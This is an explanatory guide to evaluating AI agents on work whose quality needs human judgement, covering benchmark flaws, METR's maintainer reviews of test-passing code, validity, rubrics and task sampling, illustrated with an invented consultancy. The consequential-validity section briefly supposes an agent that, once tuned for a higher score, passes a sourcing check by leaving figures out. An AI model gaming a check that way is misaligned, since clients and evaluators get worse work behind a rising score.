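# How to evaluate AI agents on tasks where quality depends on human judgement

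## Why some agent work cannot be scored with an answer key

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps, using tools such as files, a browser or a code runner, to finish a task. Companies and private users now give agents work that used to go to lawyers, designers, analysts and programmers, and they need to know whether the results are good. A program can sometimes determine this by comparing the agent's answer with an answer key, a list of correct answers written beforehand, or by running automatic checks. But a legal memo or a market study has no answer key, or has one that covers only a small part of what a competent reader cares about. Such tasks are judgement-dependent, meaning that a person, or a second AI model standing in for a person, has to judge the result. The methods for doing so come partly from software testing and partly from older fields such as exam marking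 and survey research.

### The parts of a piece of agent work

Suppose a parent asks an agent to plan three days in Lisbon for a family of five, for under 1,500 euros. The model on its own can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a browser to look up hotels, a spreadsheet to add up prices, a memory of what it has already tried, and standing instructions. The agent searches, opens pages, drops a hotel that is full, totals the cost and writes an itinerary. The itinerary is the deliverable, the finished product the agent hands over. The trajectory is the record of the searches, the sums and the dropped hotel. The workflow is the whole job, including things the agent may never see, such as the grandmother who cannot manage stairs, the parent's check of the plan, the hotel the parent swaps for another, and the trip itself.

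An evaluator has to know which of these a score describes, because one can be good when another is not. A sound itinerary can still be wrong for the family if nobody mentioned the stairs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a flight-booking agent whose last message reads "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

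According to the same guide, a score measures the model and the harness together. For evaluation purposes, the same model in a different harness is therefore a different agent. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. After a researcher fixed faults in the grading and task descriptions and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the harness, but Anthropic also reports from its work on long coding projects that harness design has a large effect on what an agent achieves.

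Trajectories are mainly useful for explaining a score. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the route it took, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. But when a score drops, someone has to read the trajectory to find out why. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* says that most teams still test agents by counting passes and failures, and so cannot tell whether an agent misread an ambiguous request or forgot to check its work before submitting.

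### Three reasons for needing a judge

Suppose a consultancy wants to compare agents that write briefing memos for its clients. One memo, which advises a bakery chain on opening in a second city, draws three complaints. A partner finds the opening paragraph too blunt. The account manager points out that the memo recommends a ten-year lease, although the client's board refuses any lease over five years. An analyst doubts the claim that shop rents in the district rose 11% last year. Each complaint requires a different kind of work from the evaluator, and a single mark out of ten would hide those differences.

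Informed people can reasonably disagree about bluntness. If eight experienced consultants read the paragraph and five like it, no hidden fact shows that the other three are wrong. The evaluator's job is to ask enough of the right people and report the five-to-three split as the finding. Pressing the eight until they agree loses information the consultancy could use, since its clients will probably split too.

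Whether the lease advice is right, by contrast, depends on the client, and eight more consultants who have never heard of the board's rule would only be guessing. The evaluator can fix this by writing the rule into the task before the agent starts and having somebody who knows the client judge the memo. Anthropic's guide likewise notes that what counts as comprehensive, or even correct, in research differs between a market scan, a check on a company before an acquisition, and a scientific report. If the evaluator leaves the rule out of the task and then marks the memo down for breaking it, the score depends on whether the agent happened to guess the rule.

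The rent figure has a right answer, and eight consultants agreeing that 11% is plausible does not make it correct. Someone has to open the source, see whether it gives the figure, and decide whether the source can be trusted. Anthropic recommends separate checks for whether the agent's sources support its claims, whether the key facts are present, and whether the sources are authoritative. The difficulty is the time this takes. If each of the invented memos contains 40 factual claims and each claim takes six minutes to check, one memo takes four hours, and checking 30 memos from each of two agents takes 240 hours. Checking ten randomly chosen claims per memo reduces the total to 60 hours, but if two of a memo's 40 claims are false, the sample will miss both 56% of the time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to estimate an agent's error rate over many memos, but a poor way to decide whether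 one memo can be sent.

In practice the three reasons often occur together, and it isn't obvious which of them is behind a disagreement between reviewers. Two experts who disagree about whether a market study is thorough may have different tastes or be picturing different clients, or only one of them may have looked at the sources. A workable way to find out is to ask each for a reason, supply the missing context and the checked facts, and ask again, since any disagreement that remains is probably about taste.

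Anthropic's guide defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This rule works well for facts and the task's stated requirements, but an evaluator who applied it to tone or design would exclude qualities that clients often notice first.

### From exam questions to software tests

For years evaluators had little need of such distinctions because they tested models with exam questions. The best-known set was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which appeared in 2020 and had multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes the usual scoring method, in which the evaluator read the probability the model gave to each answer letter and compared the most likely one with the key, without the model writing an answer. *Why it's getting harder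 to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 (guessing would earn 25%) to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores had little room to rise further, and AI companies stopped reporting them.

An agent takes many steps and changes things as it goes, whereas an exam answer is a single output. Evaluators therefore turned to tasks with an end result that a program can check, especially in software. SWE-bench, from 2023, took real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change. Two sets of tests, which the agent never sees, then run on the changed code. One set fails on the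 old code and should pass if the change solves the problem. The other passed before and should still pass if nothing else broke. In 2024 OpenAI paid experts to review 1,699 of the problems, with three experts on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard measure of coding ability.

Tests of this kind can fail good work. By February 2026, OpenAI had audited 138 Verified problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Leading models had also seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight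 months.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks and five engineers reviewed each one, so checking the answer key alone took 1,430 reviews. The engineers also found the opposite fault, tests that checked too little and could pass an incomplete repair. This was the most common problem they identified in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share that OpenAI's AI-assisted review had found.

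### What maintainers made of code that passed

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined how much unsatisfactory work passes such tests. It had four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter an open-source project, review 296 AI-written changes to their own projects. Two came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. The changes covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

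METR kept the work close to ordinary reviewing. The maintainers read each change on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, and either accepted it or requested revisions and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. For the main analysis, METR used reviews only of changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted all other changes as rejected. This could have been unfair to the agents, so METR also had maintainers review some failed changes, on 27 problems. They found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

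Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, and a raw comparison would count their inconsistency against the agents. METR therefore included 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had already accepted. In the study, the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided every acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted received a corrected score of 50%. Before the correction, the automated score was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers'. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected about half the changes that passed the tests.

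The maintainers' objections match the complaints about the bakery memo rather closely. Some changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, which are factual faults that the tests had missed and a person had to look for. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which differ from one project to the next. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, though they rated the whole group as 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Some of the rejections may come from the set-up, because the issues were old and the usual automatic checks were missing, but many look like honest differences of opinion over finishing touches.

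METR cautions that the agents behind the 24-point gap had one attempt and could not revise after feedback, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. The gap concerns what a test score means, and METR does not interpret it as a limit on what agents can do. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults.

The 68% share comes from only 47 cases, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. The gap was 43 points for pytest and 18 for scikit-learn, but pytest had only one reviewer, so it's impossible to tell whether the project or the reviewer was strict. METR found only weak signs that the gap was growing with newer models, and it warns that results might differ for models later than those it tested.

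An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, had a similar result. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects and passed the tests on 38% of them. This time METR's own staff reviewed 15 of the changes, and they found none fit to accept as it stood. They roughly estimated that the changes that had passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for the whole job.

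### Professional work, and work in its setting

If a passing score overstates usefulness even in software, where automatic tests are unusually good, a score built from the checkable parts of a legal memo deserves even less trust. Agents may also be further ahead in work that is easy to check, because developers can train models directly on tasks that a program can mark. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, but noted that these mostly covered programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up in fields where correctness is harder to verify.

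Evaluators responded by setting professional tasks and having people judge the whole deliverable. OpenAI's GDPval does this with tasks from experts in many occupations, and the Remote Labor Index does it with freelance projects. METR has moved in this direction too. It became known for rating models by the length of task they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person needs. Lee observes that those tasks were self-contained and easy to verify, unlike most office work, where goals shift and colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results, and the rest of its title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". People must score some of the new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue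 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

The most recent approach is to track what happens to an agent's work in real use. This is easy in open-source software, where decisions to accept or reject changes are public. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis, 2026) compared 1,130 agent-written and 1,130 human-written changes meant to make programs run faster, collected up to June 2026. Projects accepted 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the humans'.

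Acceptance rates for agents' pull requests reflect decisions with real consequences, unlike staged reviews, but they depend on more than quality. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes and found that 17.3% had been inactive for too long and another 5.9% had been superseded by a different change. Prejudice against AI also plays a part. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) found that maintainers' reasons for dismissing a change ranged from a failed build to "looks AI to me". METR made it harder to reject changes on that basis by hiding who wrote them, though it acknowledges that reviewers may sometimes have guessed.

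The workflow also continues after acceptance. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 accepted changes by agents and found that the odds of a later repair were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. In about 70% of cases, the same agent made the repair. An evaluation that stopped at acceptance would have missed the extra repairs, while counting them without checking who made them would have overstated the burden on people.

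Other studies measure the person and the AI together. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. The pilot adds a person working with the model to a task that a program can score.

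Evaluators can get even closer to real work by studying it inside a company, but outsiders can check the results far less easily than they can check a benchmark. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

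### The order of the work

Evaluating an agent on such tasks requires a series of decisions, and each one limits what the later ones can achieve. Many teams skip the early ones. El Filali and Bedar, citing the machine-learning practitioner Hamel Husain, describe teams that are overwhelmed by ready-made metrics and never look at what their system produced. The following order is safer.

1. Define the quality to measure, known as the construct, and the decision that the result will inform. The invented consultancy might settle on whether a client could act on the memo without asking for a rewrite.
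2. Choose tasks that represent the work, and give the agent the context a professional would have. The board's rule on leases belongs here.
3. Decide what to compare the agent with. A common choice is reference work, a human professional's deliverable for the same task.
4. Choose the form of the judgement: picking the better of two deliverables, which is comparative judgement, or scoring each alone.
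5. Write the criteria down as a rubric, often with points attached, and try it on a few deliverables before relying on it.
6. Recruit and brief the raters, the people who will judge, and check how far they agree on matters where they ought to.
7. Find out whether a language model can take over some of the grading as a model judge, by comparing its verdicts with the raters'.
8. Work out how many tasks and raters the intended claim requires, before paying for the full set.
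9. Follow the agent into real use and record what people correct, discard or do again.
10. Test the validity of the scores, meaning how far they support the claim the evaluator wants to make. For the consultancy, that means finding out whether the memos that scored well were the ones clients could use.

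## Defining good work before measuring it

The decision an evaluation has to inform determines what the evaluator has to measure. This section and later ones use the example of an invented consultancy, and all its figures are made up. It has 40 staff and sends its clients about 600 briefing memos a year. For each memo, a junior consultant spends about nine hours finding sources and writing four pages, and a partner corrects and signs the result. The firm is considering two agents, A and B, that could write the memos, and plans to give both the same 30 requests.

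| Decision | What the firm has to measure |
|---|---|
| Buy: is agent A worth paying for? | Working hours saved per memo, after corrections, on the usual mix of requests |
| Deploy: can memos go out without a partner reading them? | Share of memos with a fault that could harm the client, including on rare and difficult requests |
| Compare: A or B? | Difference in quality between their memos on the same requests |
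| Improve: what needs fixing next? | Number of memos with each kind of fault |

Say that 24 of A's 30 memos are usable, but two of the other six give advice that would put the client in breach of contract. B produces 20 usable memos and ten that are merely dull. Leaving aside chance, which matters a lot with 30 memos, A is the better purchase if a partner reads every draft. If the firm wants to send memos out unread, A's two dangerous memos probably outweigh its four extra good ones, and an average score would hide the dangerous ones. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns against this kind of averaging. It also argues that no single accuracy threshold fits every use, because the evidence required depends on how severe an error is, whether someone can reverse it, and what the alternatives are. The consultancy's alternative is a junior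 consultant, who also makes mistakes.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (2024) gives a template for turning a decision into something measurable: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". To decide on deployment, the firm would measure the share (amount) of memos (instances) with a harmful fault (concept) across all the requests it expects next year (population). A sample of thirty requests from retailers would be weak evidence about memos for its hospital clients.

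The concept should also be neither too broad nor too narrow. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, point out that a label like "legal" covers too many different jobs, while "summarization" covers only part of one. They propose naming the work activity instead, and list 18 drawn from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Two of them fit a briefing memo. Analysis means turning evidence into a supported finding, and advising means tailoring a recommendation to a particular client.

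Hua and colleagues also want benchmark reports to state the setting in which the agent worked and the product that graders scored. In one task from OpenAI's GDPval, the agent has to produce a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for US federal grants, and experts compare the result with a professional's. A good score supports a claim about producing a specified compliance document but not about administering grants, because the benchmark does not test the tool in an actual grant review.

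### The four levels of measurement

Once the decision is clear, someone still has to define words like "usable" and "harmful". *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for turning such words into numbers. It adapts the framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, whose field has long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy. The paper's running example is language model output that demeans social groups.

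1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
2. The systematized concept is the explicit definition that the evaluators choose. They might limit it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then search linguistics and social psychology for patterns that mark demeaning text, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, here a count of how often it occurs. The definition also has to state how the indicators combine, in this case by addition.
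3. The measurement instrument is whatever produces the counts: the annotators, their guidelines and examples, and the procedure for adding up. The evaluators have to choose between sociolinguists, members of the groups, and crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training.
4. The measurements are the results for particular outputs. An output that twice likens one of the groups to animals and once to a disease gets a 3.

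The evaluators check validity throughout and return to an earlier step if necessary, for example when an indicator proves too expensive to count. Separating the definition from the instrument also lets more people take part. A bakery owner can argue about whether a memo should end in one recommendation or three options, but would have little to add about how to combine annotators' scores.

Many evaluators start measuring a broad concept before defining it precisely. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both define a stereotype only in general terms, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group counts. The scores may therefore mix several definitions in unknown proportions.

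The consultancy would make the same mistake if it asked eight consultants to mark the memos out of ten for quality. If one consultant gave a memo a 4 and another gave it an 8, they could just have different ideas of a good memo. Replacing a few of the consultants could then change the scores even if the agent stayed the same.

### A good briefing memo at each level

When the invented firm asks what makes a memo good, partners say it should be rigorous, junior consultants say well sourced, and clients say clear or short. One partner wants it to "sound like us". All of these answers belong to the background concept.

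The firm defines a good memo as one that lets the person who commissioned it make the decision it concerns without asking for a rewrite. It chooses four yes-or-no indicators.

- The memo answers the question that the client asked.
- The recommendation respects the limits the client has stated, such as the bakery's refusal of any lease over five years.
- Every figure on which the recommendation depends appears in the source cited for it.
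- The memo states what would change the advice.

A memo counts as usable only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If the firm had added up the answers instead, a memo that recommends a ten-year lease would have scored three out of four. The firm leaves house style out of the test because clients can act on a memo that doesn't follow it, and it records this omission.

The instrument consists of an account manager who knows the client, a checker with access to the sources, and a form with the four questions. The form will need more detailed wording and a trial before anyone relies on it. The completed forms are the measurements. Memo 17 from agent A, for example, gets yes, yes, no, yes. The third answer is no because the report the memo cites does not contain the 11% rise in rents, so the memo counts as unusable.

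These indicators do not settle whether a memo should cover the options the firm rejected, and partners and clients disagree about this. The partners want every rejected option discussed so that they can defend the advice if it turns out badly. Clients want the recommendation and the reasons for it on two pages. When both groups mark two versions of the bakery memo, the partners give the long one 8 and the short one 4, and the clients do the reverse. With equal numbers of partners and clients, both versions average 6, although nobody thinks they are equally good. With nine partners and three clients, the long version averages 7 and the short one 5, so the make-up of the panel decides which memo counts as better.

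The two sides here want the memo for different purposes, unlike the consultants who disagreed about the blunt opening paragraph. Asking more people will not reveal which purpose is correct, so somebody with authority over the memos has to choose. The managing partner sides with the clients, because the evaluation is about whether they can act, and moves the rejected options to a file note that the firm keeps and scores separately. The choice and the reason for it go into the written definition, where anyone who disagrees can find them.

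### Finding the criteria

People asked what makes a memo good in general tend to answer with words like "clear". Interviewers learn more by asking what the client did after reading a particular memo and what the client had to phone to ask. Observation adds things that people forget to mention. Someone who sits with the bakery's finance director might see her copy one table into a board paper and never open the rest. Following a document in this way is useful because, as Hua and colleagues note, professional work usually passes to someone who has to check it, approve it or build on it. The criteria should cover what that person needs.

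A more systematic method is to collect judgements of real examples and sort the reasons into categories, which is called coding. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the "cultural appropriateness" of AI-generated images. The researchers held hour-long online workshops with ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants looked at pictures of objects that matter in their community, such as a guide cane, and said whether each picture could represent the object to the public, and why. They then listed the most important criteria.

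The researchers separated the criteria, which were visible features, from their justifications. One criterion for the guide cane ruled out wooden walking sticks, and the justification was that their users are mostly sighted. Justifications help an evaluator see when a criterion applies. If a client wants the recommendation in the first paragraph because she reads memos on the way to the meeting, that criterion may not apply to a memo for a bank whose staff read every line.

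Johnson and colleagues settled on five to ten features per object. When a researcher applied them by hand, the results matched the participants' majority view for over 80% of the images, though this is weak evidence because the same judgements had gone into the criteria. Participants had disagreed on 33% of the images. The researchers dropped highly contested features, such as red reflective tape on a cane, and acknowledge that this risks favouring dominant views. If the consultancy did the same, it would lose its most important finding, the dispute over length.

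People can also take part by testing a draft definition. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) held six two-hour workshops with 23 people on "erasure", roughly speech that disempowers social groups by ignoring differences within or between them. Participants gave their own examples and definitions before seeing the existing definition, so that it could not influence them. They also sorted statements into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful, and then marked up the researchers' definition. The researchers coded the transcripts for agreement, disputes at the boundary of the concept, and gaps.

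Participants largely agreed with the definition, but it did not cover harm that appears only across many outputs, as when a system asked for love stories always writes about heterosexual couples. The consultancy's definition has a similar gap, because each memo could meet it even if the agent recommended expansion to every client.

### Who gets left out

Interviews and workshops reach the people who are easiest to invite. Nguyen and colleagues held all their sessions in New York, and 17 of the 23 participants were between 25 and 34. The consultancy will probably talk to the executives who commission memos. It may miss the shop manager who has to carry out the advice, and former clients who left because the memos didn't help them.

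If a criterion makes no sense to members of a group, that group may have been left out when the criteria were written. Johnson and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, write its own criteria for the same objects. Its criteria for a braille notetaker, a device on which blind people read and write by touch, included a display for visual feedback. Its criteria for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, largely matched those from the workshops. A reader who knew neither object could not have told which list was wrong. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing model-written criteria to the people concerned as a quick check, and doing fuller work if they object to many of them.

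Other signs appear in a firm's own records. Clients may complain about things that no criterion covers, or one type of client may keep sending back memos that scored well.

### Kinds of validity, with a test for each

Criteria that look sensible can still produce misleading scores, so evaluators examine several kinds of validity. Papers classify these kinds differently. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats construct validity as the overall question and the other kinds as evidence for it, while *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) keeps some of them separate.

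Content validity concerns whether the criteria cover the whole concept or only the part that is easy to measure. The consultancy can check this by taking the last 50 memos that clients sent back and noting the reason for each. If 14 came back for reasons that none of the four indicators covers, the definition is incomplete.

Criterion validity is how well the scores agree with an outside sign of quality. The firm can have someone score 60 old memos without knowing what became of them, then see whether clients requested fewer rewrites of the ones that passed. If the outside sign comes later, such as next year's complaints, this is usually called predictive validity.

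Construct validity, in its narrower sense, requires scores to agree with measures of similar things (convergent validity) and to differ from measures of other things (discriminant validity). The firm can compare its scores with partners' separate opinions of the advice and with the length of the memos. If the scores follow length more closely than they follow the partners' opinions, the instrument mostly measures length.

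In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on 56 benchmarks with 53 models. They excluded eight benchmarks because of saturated scores or formatting problems, and checked whether the rest ranked the models similarly. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Benchmarks graded by a language model mostly formed their own cluster, whatever they were meant to measure.

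Desai and colleagues also found that when BBQ, a common test of social bias, is scored for accuracy, its model rankings are closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. The study left out human-graded and multi-turn tasks, so it applies to agents only by analogy. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, safety benchmarks may also agree weakly because the concepts they measure are broad, so weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the tests are bad.

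Consequential validity concerns what happens because people use the scores. The consultancy can let a developer adjust agent B until its score rises, and then give the new memos to clients. If the agent passes the question about figures by leaving figures out, using the measure has made the memos worse. Wallach and colleagues also include effects on people, such as annotators who burn out and groups who feel excluded because nobody consulted them.

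### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers do this groundwork. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and coded each article's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

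Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. About 39% chose at least some of their tasks because they were readily available, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

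These figures are expert judgements, and two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed moderately (0.52 beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The review also omits benchmarks that companies published outside the conferences. Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) relied at least partly on exact matching with a correct answer, and only 13.0% used human ratings, so the findings provide little direct evidence about work that depends on human judgement. A vague definition probably does more harm in such work, because raters have no answer key.

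In their recommendation on definitions, Bean and colleagues advise designers to state what they exclude and to measure the parts of a composite quality separately. When a term is disputed, it can help to say what it does not mean. Their example is that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. The consultancy could add that a memo is not good if the client enjoys it but cannot act on it.

### The objection that this takes too long

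Defining good work carefully is slow, and the definition is never quite finished. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of data scientists, cites evidence that evaluators need several rounds of refinement before their criteria fit the outputs they see. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked two experts to assess three written definitions each, which took each expert about 15 hours. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that case-by-case approaches rarely scale.

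If an evaluator doesn't define good work, each rater will supply their own definition. Writing the definition also takes less time than scoring. For the invented consultancy, twelve one-hour interviews take 24 person-hours, coding the notes takes 16, and a four-hour meeting of five people takes 20. The total is 60 hours, a quarter of the 240 needed to check every factual claim in the two agents' memos. The firm would have to repeat much of that checking if it found out afterwards that it had scored the wrong thing.

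Language models can help draft definitions. Agarwal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. On several points, experts rated its definitions above those extracted from published papers, though the papers had not been written for this purpose. The model's drafts were often inconsistent. One defined target groups by a list of protected characteristics, then omitted some of them from the annotators' categories. The researchers recommend such drafts only as a starting point, and they did not test whether the definitions improve annotation.

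A definition doesn't have to be final to be useful, but it has to stay fixed while the firm compares A with B, and it should carry a date. If clients later persuade the firm to add a criterion, the firm can rescore the old memos or stop comparing old scores with new ones. Wallach and colleagues call for stronger evidence of validity where the stakes are higher, and the firm can use the same rule to limit how much work it puts into the definition. For a one-month trial in which a partner reads every draft, an afternoon with three clients may be enough. Far more work would be justified if the firm planned to send out 600 memos a year without reading them first.

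## Choosing tasks that represent the work

A score measures how an agent did on the tasks in the test. To claim more, for instance that the agent can write a consultancy's memos, an evaluator needs tasks that represent all the memos the claim covers. This requires a list of the work and a rule for drawing tasks from it.

### Listing the work

The invented consultancy can make such a list, which survey researchers call a sampling frame, from its own records. It exports last year's 600 memo requests and notes each one's question type, its fee, the hours the memo took and what a bad memo could have cost. Requests the firm declined because the fee was too small also belong on the list if a cheap agent would make them worth accepting.

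If the firm drew 30 requests at random, each type would appear roughly in proportion to its share of the list. If 60 of the 600 requests concern leases and contracts, the sample would include about three of them, and roughly one time in 25 it would include none. Mistakes do the most harm in lease and contract memos, so the firm sorts the list into three types of request and draws ten at random from each, a method known as stratified sampling. Random selection still matters within each type, because partners who choose "typical" requests from memory will probably choose memorable ones.

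Public benchmarks often select tasks by economic value. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started with the sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP, then took the five mainly digital occupations in each with the largest total pay. *JobBench* (2026) objects that this treats AI as a replacement for workers. It instead used a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like an agent to take over each of their duties. The consultancy faces a similar choice between the memos that earn the most and those its junior consultants most dislike writing.

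Selecting tasks by difficulty is riskier. *OccuBench* (2026) removed tasks that agents always or never solved, and kept the hardest version of each remaining task. This separates strong agents from weak ones, but the score is a poor measure of how much ordinary work an agent can do. The consultancy would do better to include short and long memos in roughly their usual proportions.

### How weighting changes a ranking

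The firm now has ten results of each type for each agent, and the totals are still 24 usable memos from A and 20 from B. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Type of request | Requests a year | Cost of one unusable memo | A: usable | B: usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market update | 360 | €500 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Expansion advice | 180 | €2,000 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Leases and contracts | 60 | €21,000 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
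| **Weighted by frequency** | | | **92%** | **62%** |
| **Weighted by cost of failure** | | | **63%** | **74%** |

The frequency score weights the three types by their shares of the year's requests, which are 60%, 30% and 10%. The other score weights each type by its number of requests multiplied by the cost of a failure, which gives 10%, 20% and 70%. If the memos went out unread, A's failures would cost about €666,000 a year and B's about €468,000. If a partner reads every draft, a failure mostly takes up the partner's time, and the frequency score is the better guide. The raw totals, 80% and 67%, suit neither case because the firm deliberately sampled a larger share of lease requests than it receives.

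The €21,000 is a guess, so the firm should work out how far it could be wrong. With the other figures unchanged, B is cheaper whenever a bad lease memo costs more than €10,000. The firm should also set the weights before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, a partner who likes agent A can choose weights that favour it. B's lead on leases comes from three memos out of ten and could easily be luck.

Real rankings shift in the same way, though less dramatically. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 500 random requests from public chat logs, and the open model gpt-oss-120b tied for first place. When the models were tested on work requests from the same logs, with 50 for each of 143 work activities, gpt-oss-120b came first by a clear margin. The models differed most on activities that involve instructing or advising, and least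 on verification and keeping records.

### Where the tasks come from

Few test tasks are more realistic than requests taken from actual use, but these requests cover only what people already ask AI to do. Wan and colleagues searched almost 4.5 million public conversations and found at least 50 suitable requests for only 6.9% of the work activities in the O\*NET database. They estimate that a far more expensive search would have reached 38.6% at most. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) adds that a task's presence in such logs doesn't show whether AI can do it reliably. Models may also have been trained on public logs. They are less likely to have been trained on a firm's private requests, but those contain client secrets, and removing the secrets can make a task easier. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham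 (2026) suspect that cleaning has simplified the data in several benchmarks.

An evaluator can also buy finished jobs. The Remote Labor Index paid freelancers $41 on average for an old project, although the original clients had paid about $600. The projects had to produce results that people could judge by looking or listening, so the set leans towards design, video and music. Some of the finished work is also online. The benchmark blocks agents from those pages, but Brand and Burnham point out that other sites may hold copies.

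Professionals can write new tasks, as they did for GDPval. They can invent the client, which solves most of the privacy problem, and no model can have seen a task before its publication. But Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000. Realism also depends on how careful the writers are. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate how representative each GDPval task was, and the ratings averaged 4.43 out of 5. Wan and colleagues had models write requests instead, for under $1,000. On 20 activities, the ranking of models on these requests correlated at 0.67 with their ranking on real requests (1 would be perfect agreement). That is probably good enough for a rough screening of models, but not for choosing between two that perform similarly.

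Tasks can also become outdated. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened. Last year's requests to the consultancy have the same problem, because the agent may find a news story about the bakery's new shop. The consultancy can use its most recent requests instead, or block pages published after the original memo.

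### Which occupations the benchmarks cover

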